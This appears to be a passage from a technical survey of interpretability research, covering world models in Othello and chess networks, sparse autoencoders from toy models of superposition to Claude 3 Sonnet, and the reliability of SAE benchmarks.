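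However, the championship network's score of zero overstates the problem. Expert players avoid bad moves, so a network that imitates them should give many legal moves very little probability. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) object that the probability cutoff is arbitrary and that ordinary next-token training on expert games doesn't separate illegal moves from merely bad ones. A legal but poor move might get a probability of 0.011 after one transcript and 0.009 after the other, and that alone would make the pair fail. With 30 continuations of about 30 moves each, every pair must pass about 900 checks. If the two transcripts disagreed on one check in 200, independently, only about 1% of pairs would pass. This problem doesn't affect the synthetic network, because when ten moves are legal, random play gives each a probability of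 about 0.1, far above the cutoff.

A second experiment avoids the cutoff. Vafa and colleagues let each network play whole games using its top prediction, but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. Without replacements, both networks always finished legally. When each move had a 1% chance of replacement, the championship network finished 66% of games legally. About 55% of games would have had no replacements, so one or two replacements must have led to an illegal move in roughly three-quarters of the others. At a 10% chance, it finished only 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the synthetic network. The championship network plays legally when a game follows familiar sequences, but usually makes an illegal move after the game departs from them.

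### One network, two sets of rules

Natural training data also mixes several sets of rules, so a network must infer which set applies. Chawla and colleagues reproduced this problem in Othello by training networks on equal numbers of ordinary games and games from a variant. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of each trapped line. This variant differs from ordinary Othello only once a move traps three or more discs in a row, so many transcripts are legal in both games but lead to different boards.

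The best prediction after such a transcript $s$ is an average over the possible games $g$, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$P(x\mid s)=\sum_g P(g\mid s)\,P(x\mid s,g).$$

In random play, a legal move is more likely when there are fewer alternatives. If a position offers 8 legal moves under one set of rules and 10 under the other, a move that is legal under both multiplies the odds in favour of the first set by 10/8. The researchers scored predictions so that 1 means a perfect match with this average and 0 means uniform guessing. Every network scored above 0.98.

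The two games share most of their board representation, and a small circuit in layers 4 and 5 (counting from 1) handles the conflict between them. An MLP in layer 4 writes a signal on the squares where the two boards disagree, and one attention head in layer 5 passes it to that layer's MLP. Chawla and colleagues tested the circuit on transcripts that could still belong to either game, measuring the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one of them. Without steering, 48% of that probability went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering the circuit in one direction raised this share to 68%, and steering it in the other lowered it to 1%. Steering another head in the same layer had no effect.

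Removing the circuit only slightly lowers the probability the model puts on legal moves, from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability it puts on moves legal only in the wrong game rises about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. Someone measuring only average accuracy would therefore miss the loss of the component that chooses which rules to apply.

The network handles the variant in which trapped discs disappear differently. That game allows so many moves that a transcript which is also legal in ordinary Othello is almost certainly from ordinary Othello. Chawla and colleagues expect only about 19 of the variant's 20 million training games to still be legal in both games at move 10. On transcripts that are legal in both, probes at layer 5 read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with about 67%. The variant's rules still determine its board exactly, but tracking that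 board on these transcripts would hardly have improved the network's predictions during training. Steering in layers 2 and 3 partly restored the variant's board, whereas steering in layer 5 did almost nothing. The researchers trained each network only once, so the exact layers may differ in another run.

### When the model breaks the rules

The synthetic network still makes illegal moves occasionally. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, sorted these into moves to occupied squares, moves to empty squares that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. They report an illegal-move probability that reaches 7.1% at move 58. Their main text describes this as the chance that the next move is illegal, but their appendix defines it as a cumulative probability over the game so far. When the network generated 1,000 games by sampling from its own probabilities,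 11.5% contained an illegal move. That is about 0.2% per move, well above the 0.01% that Li and colleagues measured, but they checked only the network's top prediction, whereas sampling sometimes picks an unlikely move.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether illegal moves can be detected from the network's activations. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one and read the residual stream after layer 5. They evaluated each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random illegal move higher than a random legal one (0.5 is chance). A linear probe trained on labelled examples reached 0.94.

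Their other detector needs no labels. It measures how far the activation vector travels between consecutive moves,

$$d_t=\lVert z_t-z_{t-1}\rVert_2,$$

and compares this with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game. Illegal moves tend to produce shorter steps. After comparing the steps in a short window before and after each move, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.68. It did best on moves that trap nothing (about 0.76) and worst on moves to occupied squares (about 0.60). The researchers repeated the measurement on the dictionary coefficients of eight kinds of SAE, and the best of them raised the overall score to about 0.75.

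The detector picks up a real difference between legal and illegal moves, but it would work poorly as an alarm. It catches 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flags 32% of legal ones at the threshold the researchers chose for the raw activations. If only 0.2% of moves are illegal, it would raise more than 200 false alarms for every violation it caught. The researchers also inserted the illegal moves themselves, so the test shows that the network reacts to a broken rule in its input. It doesn't show whether the activations could be used to detect the network's own mistakes, which is harder to establish.

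### How much depends on the training games

Li and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture to play Othello. The one trained on random games handles the board almost perfectly, while the one trained on expert games breaks down after a few unexpected moves. The random games cover many more kinds of position, which may explain the difference. But the random training set is also about 180 times larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the style of the games from that of their number.

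The results for chess are different. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks and tested each by playing legal moves against it until it made an illegal one. None followed the rules reliably. An opponent that chose its moves to provoke errors succeeded at least 97% of the time against every network trained on random games. An opponent that moved at random succeeded 67% of the time against a network trained on 10 million random games, but only 11% of the time against one trained on 16 million human games. Against networks trained on 500,000 games, the random opponent succeeded 95% of the time if the training games were random and 82% if they were high-quality. More data helped with both kinds of game, and training on random games had no advantage in this test.

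The championship network is probably a better comparison for language models than the synthetic network. Expert players, like writers, act with a purpose, and ordinary text contains few of the odd but permissible continuations common in random play. Most of the clean results on Othello-GPT come from the synthetic network, so a researcher who uses them to predict what a language model contains is relying on the network whose training data is less like text.

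Even for the synthetic network, knowing all the rules gives a reference answer for the board and the legal moves but not for the steps between them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* offers its map from rules to neurons as a benchmark for other interpretability methods, which would extend the reference answer to the computation itself. But the map was itself produced by an interpretability method, and it accounts for less than half of layer 5 at the paper's own cutoff. If a new method's results conflict with the map, either could be wrong. A disagreement about what is on square D5 is much easier to settle, because anyone can replay the game.

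## Sparse autoencoders: from a toy network to Claude

Researchers have no equivalent of the Othello board for ordinary text, but they hope that sparse autoencoders will find a model's features without one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pursued this idea in progressively larger models, from a toy network in 2022 to a one-layer language model in 2023 and a commercial model in 2024.

### Five features in two dimensions

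Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Their toy network compresses a vector $x$ of $n$ features into a shorter vector $h$ of $m$ numbers, then tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $b$ is a learned offset. Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature. The data is artificial, so the researchers know every feature. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

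With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on how sparse they are. If the features are nearly always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so they overlap by $\cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31$. All other pairs are 144° apart, with a cosine of about $-0.81$. Suppose the directions have length 1 and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1. Going round the pentagon, the network reads

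$$W^\top h \approx (1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31).$$

ReLU removes the negative numbers, and an offset of $-0.31$ removes the two false signals from the neighbours. The result, $(0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, identifies the right feature but understates its value.

If the first and third features are both active, the readings become $(0.19, 0.62, 0.19, -0.5, -0.5)$. After the same offset, only the second feature remains, which isn't in the input. The pentagon therefore works only if features rarely occur together. Two or more of the five are active in about 8% of inputs at 90% sparsity, compared with 81% at 50% sparsity.

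Elhage and colleagues also found that the best arrangement changes abruptly as sparsity or importance varies. They suspected that the neat geometry was partly specific to the toy network, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### A language model with one layer

The next step was to study a small model trained on real text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP. They chose one layer partly because such a model probably has fewer features than a larger one, so a small dictionary, which takes less compute to train, might cover most of them. They could also train the model on 100 billion tokens, far more text than its size called for, which they hoped would produce cleaner representations. And because no further layers follow the MLP, each feature affects the logits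 almost linearly, so the researchers could calculate which tokens it makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this near-linear path to the output also makes linear features more likely in this model, so finding them is weaker evidence about deeper models.

They had first tried to build models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. The neurons still responded to unrelated things, and a model with a single on-off neuron shows why. Suppose every text has exactly one of four equally common features, and each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron activates for only one feature, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron activates for two of the features, the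 model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so next-token training favors the neuron that responds to two features.

So they left the model as it was and trained an SAE on its MLP activations. In the toy network, $h$ is a sum of feature directions weighted by the features' values. An SAE tries to work backwards from $h$ when both the directions and the values are unknown:

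$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (h-b) + c_i\big), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i.$$

Training adjusts the encoder vectors $e_i$, the offsets $b$ and $c_i$, and the dictionary directions $\phi_i$ (each of length 1) to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i.$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises large coefficients and pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Bricken and colleagues looked for a better measure of a dictionary's quality than this loss but did not find one. They describe toy models with known features as crucial to their early progress.

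Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 items, and they focused on one with 4,096. One of the authors scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activation strengths, because a neuron that looks specific when strongly active may respond to unrelated text when weakly active. The researchers regarded a score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a 0 meant the annotator couldn't guess what the neuron represented. This test covered only 162 features and neurons, but an automated test gave similar results. Given a written explanation of a feature, a language model was right 74% of the time about which tokens the feature promotes, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

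One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Removing the feature made Arabic text harder for the model to predict. No single neuron responds as specifically to Arabic script, and the one that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

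Larger dictionaries divided features more finely. The 512-item dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The 4,096-item dictionary had three. One responds mainly to letters and another to digits, and the researchers eventually worked out that the third responds to base64 strings that encode readable text. They had not expected the model to make this distinction, so they would not have trained a probe for it.

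SAEs also worked on models with more than one layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) applied them to small Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues took such results as a sign that their one-layer findings would generalise to deeper models, but the models tested were still much smaller than a commercial one.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

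In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. Some dictionary items were "dead", meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary items | Share dead | Live items |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
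| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

An eightfold increase in dictionary size, from 4 million to 34 million items, produced only about four times as many live items. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 items were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Many of the features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE's training data was all text. Another responds to errors in computer code. It activates on a division by zero and on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

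To test whether such features affect behaviour, Templeton and colleagues fixed them at unusually high or low values. Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge feature was set to ten times its normal maximum. It produced an error message for correct code when the code-error feature was set to three times its maximum. When that feature was strongly negative, Claude responded to faulty code with the output a corrected version would have produced. A third feature responds to functions that add numbers. When the researchers raised it while Claude was processing a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

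These edits show that the directions can cause the expected behaviour. But the edits set the features to values several times larger than any that occur naturally, so they are weaker evidence about what the features do in normal use. The evidence is stronger for the addition feature, because it also ranked among the ten features that contributed most when the model ran code containing an addition.

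In their abstract, Templeton and colleagues name two significant limitations of their work. Their set of features is incomplete, and they have no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. They could check that a feature's strongest activations matched its description, but found it harder to measure how often the feature stayed inactive when it should have been active.

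### What the early successes had left open

SAE features are known to sometimes stay off when they should activate. One cause is feature absorption, in which a specific dictionary item takes over part of the role of a more general one. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions of length 1 for San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, and both are active whenever a text mentions the bridge. A dictionary with one item for each direction needs two coefficients of 1 on such a text, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. If the bridge item instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reproduce the same vector alone with a coefficient of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector perfectly, so training favours the second because its penalty is lower. Its San Francisco item stays off when a text mentions the bridge, so anyone using that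 item to detect texts about San Francisco would miss those texts.

The five-feature toy couldn't reveal this problem, because its features occur independently, so none implies another. The one-layer model gave a hint of it. The main Arabic feature did not activate on the prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature activated on exactly those cases. Bricken and colleagues described this as several features jointly representing Arabic, which may also be true.

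Barez and colleagues also list instability across seeds as a failure of SAEs. In the one-layer study, however, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different seed and found close matches in its dictionary for the four features they had studied in detail, with activation correlations from 0.85 to 0.92. They had picked those four because simple rules can identify the relevant text, such as Arabic letters or strings of DNA code, and there is less reason to expect matches for vaguer features. A dictionary with fewer items than the model has features must merge some of them, and two training runs may merge different ones.

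The reconstruction error is also hard to eliminate. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the output of their 4,096-item SAE, the model kept 79% of the MLP's benefit to prediction. With 131,072 items, it kept 94.5%. Reducing the lost benefit from 21% to 5.5% therefore took 32 times as many items, and the researchers expected each further gain to need still more.

An SAE can reconstruct its input well using the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance. A figure such as 65% of variance explained is therefore little evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The result doesn't show what share of Claude's features Anthropic found,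 because Claude's activations may be quite unlike the synthetic data.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They had tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful user requests.

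They used the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2, an open Google model. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's refusals) that hadn't appeared in training. They expected detectors built on a few SAE features to handle the new prompts better than ordinary linear probes, which can more easily pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

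They found the opposite. The linear probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. A detector using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. With about 20 features it fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

This is partly because the SAE lost relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones. Smith and colleagues also suggest that "harmful intent" may not reduce to a few basic features, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many of them. The SAE would then be less at fault but no more useful, because people want to detect concepts like harmful intent.

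A failure on one task could be bad luck, and Smith and colleagues say this result alone wouldn't have changed their plans. They also cite disappointing results from other groups on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. For example, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on a wide variety of datasets and found that the probes rarely had an advantage. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results", but the improvements disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare against.

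There is still a case for SAEs. According to Smith and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found that SAE probes did slightly better than linear ones at detecting misuse related to biology. An SAE can also reveal something that nobody had thought to probe for. In the DeepMind study, an SAE feature for question marks separated the harmless training prompts from the harmful ones, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too. But Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such flaws with simpler methods.

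Smith and colleagues therefore kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour and checking datasets. The SAE used to check a dataset doesn't have to belong to the model that will use the data, so a researcher can look for flaws with an SAE on Gemma 2 and then train a detector on a larger model. Others have adapted the method. A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues covers transcoders, which imitate an MLP's computation and which researchers use to trace circuits, and crosscoders, which look for features that span several layers. Smith and colleagues were no more optimistic about these successors than about SAEs.

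### Whether superposition and SAEs carried over

Superposition probably does occur in large language models, but the evidence is less direct than in the toy network. Templeton and colleagues sampled features from their smallest dictionary and found that 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers. Superposition would produce this result, but features can also spread across neurons without outnumbering the dimensions. The millions of live dictionary items don't prove superposition either, because the researchers chose the size of the dictionary, and a larger one splits the same feature into more pieces.

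In the one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues found tight clusters of related features, such as those for base64, rather than the evenly spaced directions seen in the toy network. They concluded that the theory based on the toy network had not accounted well enough for features that occur together and have similar effects on the output.

Elhage and colleagues had also proposed a stronger idea, that a network in superposition roughly simulates a much larger one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews theoretical work suggesting a limit to this idea. For certain families of simple logical tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. A model may therefore hold many more features than it could compute with the same width.

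SAEs find interpretable directions in large models as well as small ones, and intervening on some of these directions changes a large model's behaviour in the expected way. They don't give a complete account of a large model's features, but they didn't give one for the one-layer transformer either. Researchers could also have discovered on the one-layer model that a linear probe might detect a concept better than an SAE feature does. *Towards Monosemanticity* compared the interpretability scores of features with those of neurons, which are a weak baseline. A linear probe for Arabic script would have been a harder test, and it would have taken very little compute on a model that small.

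## Chess and Othello models as tests of sparse autoencoders

Board games let researchers check part of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary against the known state of the board. Othello-GPT represents the board linearly and uses that representation to choose moves, so a good dictionary should capture the board in some form. A program can compare thousands of dictionary features with the true board, so no one has to interpret them by hand.

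Adam Karvonen trained a chess model with the same architecture as Othello-GPT on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The model processes each game as text in standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", one character at a time, so it has to combine several characters to recover a single move. It predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. As with Othello-GPT, linear probes can recover the board state only when their labels are "mine" and "yours". The chess games are closer to language than randomly generated Othello games because people with plans produced them and their positions contain both common and very rare patterns.

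### An early search for single squares

In early 2024, a researcher trained an SAE with 1,024 hidden units on an Othello network and compared each unit with the board. Each of the 60 squares outside the centre could be empty, "mine" or "yours", which gave 180 features to look for. A unit matched a feature if it separated positions with the feature from those without it at an AUROC above 0.9. Linear probes passed this test for all 180 features, but the SAE had matching units for only 9. All 9 were for empty squares, which are easier to detect because a square outside the centre stays empty until its name appears in the transcript. The count rose to 33 after the researcher moved to an earlier layer and let the SAE's encoder and decoder use separate weights.

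Poor training of the network may have contributed to these results. It was trained on 640,000 games instead of 20 million, and about 5% of its predictions were illegal moves, compared with 0.01% for the original Othello-GPT. But another team trained SAEs on the original network and reported very similar results, so poor training can't be the main explanation.

Other researchers objected that nobody should expect one item per square. Othello-GPT has to predict legal moves, which depend on lines of discs, and the sparsity penalty rewards an SAE for giving a common combination its own item. One item seemed to respond when five squares in a line, F2 to F6, all held white discs. A person can easily understand such an item, but it counts as a miss in a search for single squares.

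The reply was that this is exactly the concern. A network may contain a representation that people understand, while an SAE trained on that network leaves it out and finds other interpretable features instead. Someone looking for a particular feature in a language model would then miss it and have no board to check against. Both sides have a point, but they disagree about what counts as success. If the combinations together still determine the whole board, the SAE has kept the information and only divided it differently.

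### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, created a separate score for each kind of success. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, using the residual stream after the sixth layer and dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 items. Their list of board properties has 768 entries for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello ("mine" or "yours" on 64 squares). It also includes some strategic properties of chess positions.

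An item's coefficient $\alpha_i$ can take any value from zero upwards, so they first convert it to "on" or "off". The item is on when its coefficient exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest value it ever reaches:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \alpha_i(x) > t\,\alpha_i^{\max},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a property $g$, such as "my knight is on f3", precision is the share of positions with the item on that have the property. Recall is the share of positions with the property in which the item is on. The $F_1$ score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. Coverage takes the best item for each property and averages the results:

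$$\text{Coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\ \max_{t,\,i}\ F_1(\phi_{i,t};\,g).$$

Board reconstruction allows several items to share the work. On 1,000 games, the researchers find the set $H_g$ of all items that indicate property $g$ with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that $g$ holds whenever any item in $H_g$ is on. They then compare the full predicted board $\hat b$ with the true board $b$:

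$$\hat b_g(x)=\max_{i\in H_g}\phi_{i,t}(x),\qquad \text{Reconstruction}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}F_1\big(\hat b(x),\,b(x)\big).$$

They try ten values of $t$ and keep the best.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 chess positions, 400 have a knight on f3, 300 have a pawn on e4, and 200 have both. A dictionary item comes on in exactly those 200. For the knight, its precision is 100% but its recall is only 50%, so

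$$F_1=\frac{2\times 1\times 0.5}{1+0.5}\approx 0.67.$$

A second item comes on in the other 200 positions, where the knight is on f3 and there is no pawn on e4. It also scores 0.67 for the knight, so adding it doesn't improve coverage. But one of the two items is on whenever the knight is on f3, and neither is on otherwise, so reconstruction places the knight correctly every time. A dictionary that stores the board as combinations of pieces will therefore have high reconstruction and low coverage.

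### What the dictionaries recovered

Karvonen and colleagues found that pattern in both games. The table gives the best score from any of their SAEs.

| Game and score | SAE on an untrained network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

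The critics of the single-square search were therefore largely right about Othello, since the dictionary contained most of the board, spread across features that represent combinations. The chess figures are less certain because another table in the same paper gives 0.41 and 0.67, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Reconstruction also requires labelled games to work out which features indicate which squares, and nobody has such labels for most of what a language model represents.

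A network with the same architecture but random weights serves as a control. SAEs trained on it recover almost none of the board, so the high scores on the trained networks reflect something those networks learned.

The control works this well only because the researchers don't score chess pieces that are still on their starting squares. Anyone who knows how far a game has progressed can guess where most of those pieces are. An SAE trained on activations after the chess model's first layer, where probes recover very little of the board, has a reconstruction score of 0.01 when these pieces are excluded and 0.52 when they are included.

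The strategic properties show how misleading a score can be without its controls.

| Chess property | Linear probe | SAE reconstruction | SAE reconstruction, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| An en passant capture is available | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

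The score of 0.97 for the queen shows little, since an untrained network gives almost the same result, probably because queens tend to disappear as a game goes on. The score for en passant is much more impressive because the untrained network scores zero. This pawn capture is legal only on the move immediately after an opposing pawn has advanced two squares. For "can give check", the trained network clearly has the information and the SAE loses most of it. A pin, where a piece can't move without exposing its own king, is harder to judge. The linear probe does poorly too, so the network may not represent pins as a direction, in which case the SAE had no such direction to find.

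Linear probes outperform the SAEs in almost every case. These board-game results were early evidence that SAEs are a poor way to detect properties for which labels already exist. Kantamneni and colleagues and Google DeepMind's team reached the same conclusion about language models the following year.

### Penalising the number of active items

Karvonen and colleagues also used the games to test p-annealing, a new way to train SAEs. The usual penalty, $\lambda\sum_i\alpha_i$, is meant to keep most coefficients at zero, but it also reduces the ones that should be large. In the simplest case, a single item has to reproduce a signal of strength $x$, and training minimises

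$$(x-\alpha)^2+\lambda\alpha.$$

The minimum is at $\alpha=x-\lambda/2$ (for $x$ larger than $\lambda/2$), so the coefficient always comes out too small, which researchers call shrinkage. A penalty on the number of active items wouldn't cause shrinkage, but it gives gradient descent no slope to follow, because that number jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a coefficient becomes positive.

With p-annealing, the penalty changes gradually from one kind to the other. It has the form

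$$\lambda\sum_i\alpha_i^{\,p},$$

and $p$ falls from 1 to 0.2 during training. At $p=1$, two coefficients of 1 cost the same as a single coefficient of 2. At $p=0.2$, the pair still costs $2\lambda$ but the single coefficient costs only $2^{0.2}\lambda\approx1.15\lambda$, so training prefers to use fewer items. Starting with a low $p$ tends to trap the SAE in a poor solution, which is why the researchers lower it gradually. They also keep adjusting $\lambda$ so that the total penalty doesn't jump. If all active coefficients were the same size, the downward pull on each would end up at a fifth of its original strength, which explains why shrinkage falls.

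The main alternative at the time was the Gated SAE. It uses one calculation to decide which items are active and another to set their coefficients, and it applies the penalty only to the first. The Gated SAE also reduces shrinkage, but each pass takes 50% more compute.

In both games, p-annealing improved on the standard SAE. The comparison with Gated SAEs is less clear. Karvonen and colleagues describe the two as comparable on coverage, but elsewhere write that p-annealing shows "clear improvements" on the new scores. On chess, Gated SAEs did better on an older measure, how well the network still predicts moves when the SAE's output replaces its activations. Dictionaries of 8,192 items also did better than those of 4,096 on the new scores, a difference that didn't appear in the older measures of reconstruction and sparsity.

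### Whether the ranking holds for language models

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the language models Pythia-160M and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and scored them on eight measures. The designs included the standard SAE, the Gated SAE and p-annealing, so the Gemma results can be compared with those from the chess and Othello models.

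| Comparison | Chess and Othello | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE against the other two | standard is worse | standard is worse on most measures |
| p-annealing against Gated | close, p-annealing perhaps ahead | Gated preserves predictions better, p-annealing has less absorption |
| Larger dictionaries | better on both new scores | better reconstruction, but more absorption in most designs |

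The standard SAE came last on Gemma, as it had on the board games. This is only weak evidence that the games can rank methods, because any one of three designs would come last by chance a third of the time. Older measures had also ranked the standard SAE behind the other two, so the games weren't needed to show this. The order of the other two designs on Gemma depends on the measure. The benefit of larger dictionaries carried over only partly.

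On Gemma, SAEs with p-annealing had less absorption than either standard or Gated ones. This is surprising because p-annealing should favor absorption more strongly than the standard penalty does. In the earlier example of San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, absorption reduced the standard penalty from $2\lambda$ to $1.41\lambda$, and with $p=0.2$ it would reduce the penalty to $1.07\lambda$. Simple arguments from the penalty are evidently a poor guide to what a full-sized SAE learns.

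The most successful design on Gemma was the Matryoshka SAE, which wasn't among the methods in the board-game study. It is a set of nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activations by itself. The small dictionaries have room only for general features, which the larger ones can't easily absorb. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, although they were only middling at reconstruction.

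But the ranking differed somewhat even between the two language models. One of the five measures, spurious correlation removal, starts from a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The researchers delete the dictionary items most closely linked to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession. Matryoshka SAEs had a clear advantage on Gemma but none on Pythia-160M. *SAEBench* attributes this difference to the smaller model's probably less robust representations of professions and demographic traits. If so, a small language model may be a poor testbed for comparing SAEs on concepts it has barely learned.

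### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

A ranking may fail to carry over because the benchmark is flawed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the measures in the *SAEBench* software and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the items linked to one category and checks whether this damages only that category's classifier.

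Both measures failed basic tests. At some settings their scores fell as the SAEs received more training, which would mean an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. When Chanin repeated targeted probe perturbation on the same SAE with different seeds, the standard deviation at one setting was 23% of the average score. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average for the most reliable measure, a form of sparse probing that tests a few dictionary items on 113 datasets.

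Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations made from 16,384 known features, so that each SAE's true quality could be calculated. Scores on targeted probe perturbation, at its standard setting, had essentially no correlation with how well the dictionary matched the true features ($-0.03$). On spurious correlation removal, a dictionary built directly from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When this test deleted 500 dictionary items instead of 10, its scores had a correlation of $-0.64$ with true quality, so better dictionaries tended to score worse.

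These are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had come first, so the evidence for that design now comes from the other three. The loss of its advantage on Pythia-160M is also harder to interpret, because it was measured by spurious correlation removal. Even sound measures are less reliable for ranking similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four SAEs with very different designs and settings, the measures gave moderately similar rankings (an average rank correlation of 0.44), but their rankings of four Matryoshka variants were almost unrelated (0.08). Gated SAEs and p-annealing performed similarly on the board games, and current language benchmarks may be too imprecise to show which is better.

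A high score can also be misleading by itself. In automated interpretability tests, a language model describes a dictionary item from texts that activate it, and a language model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs can appear to interpret randomly initialised transformers, which prompted a similar check in *SAEBench*. In that check, SAEs on a trained one-billion-parameter Pythia model scored only slightly higher than SAEs on the same architecture with random weights, and both scored far higher than the raw activations.

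A plausible reason is that a random network still passes on information about which words it has read. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and the description accurately predicts when the feature will respond, but this reveals nothing about what the network has learned. Other measures, including sparse probing, did distinguish the trained network from the random one.

Sparse probing has a different weakness. According to Chanin's summary, Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. A measure can therefore rank trained SAEs fairly well and still give a high score to a dictionary that has learned very little. On chess, reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the untrained-network control, a much larger gap than most of the language measures show.

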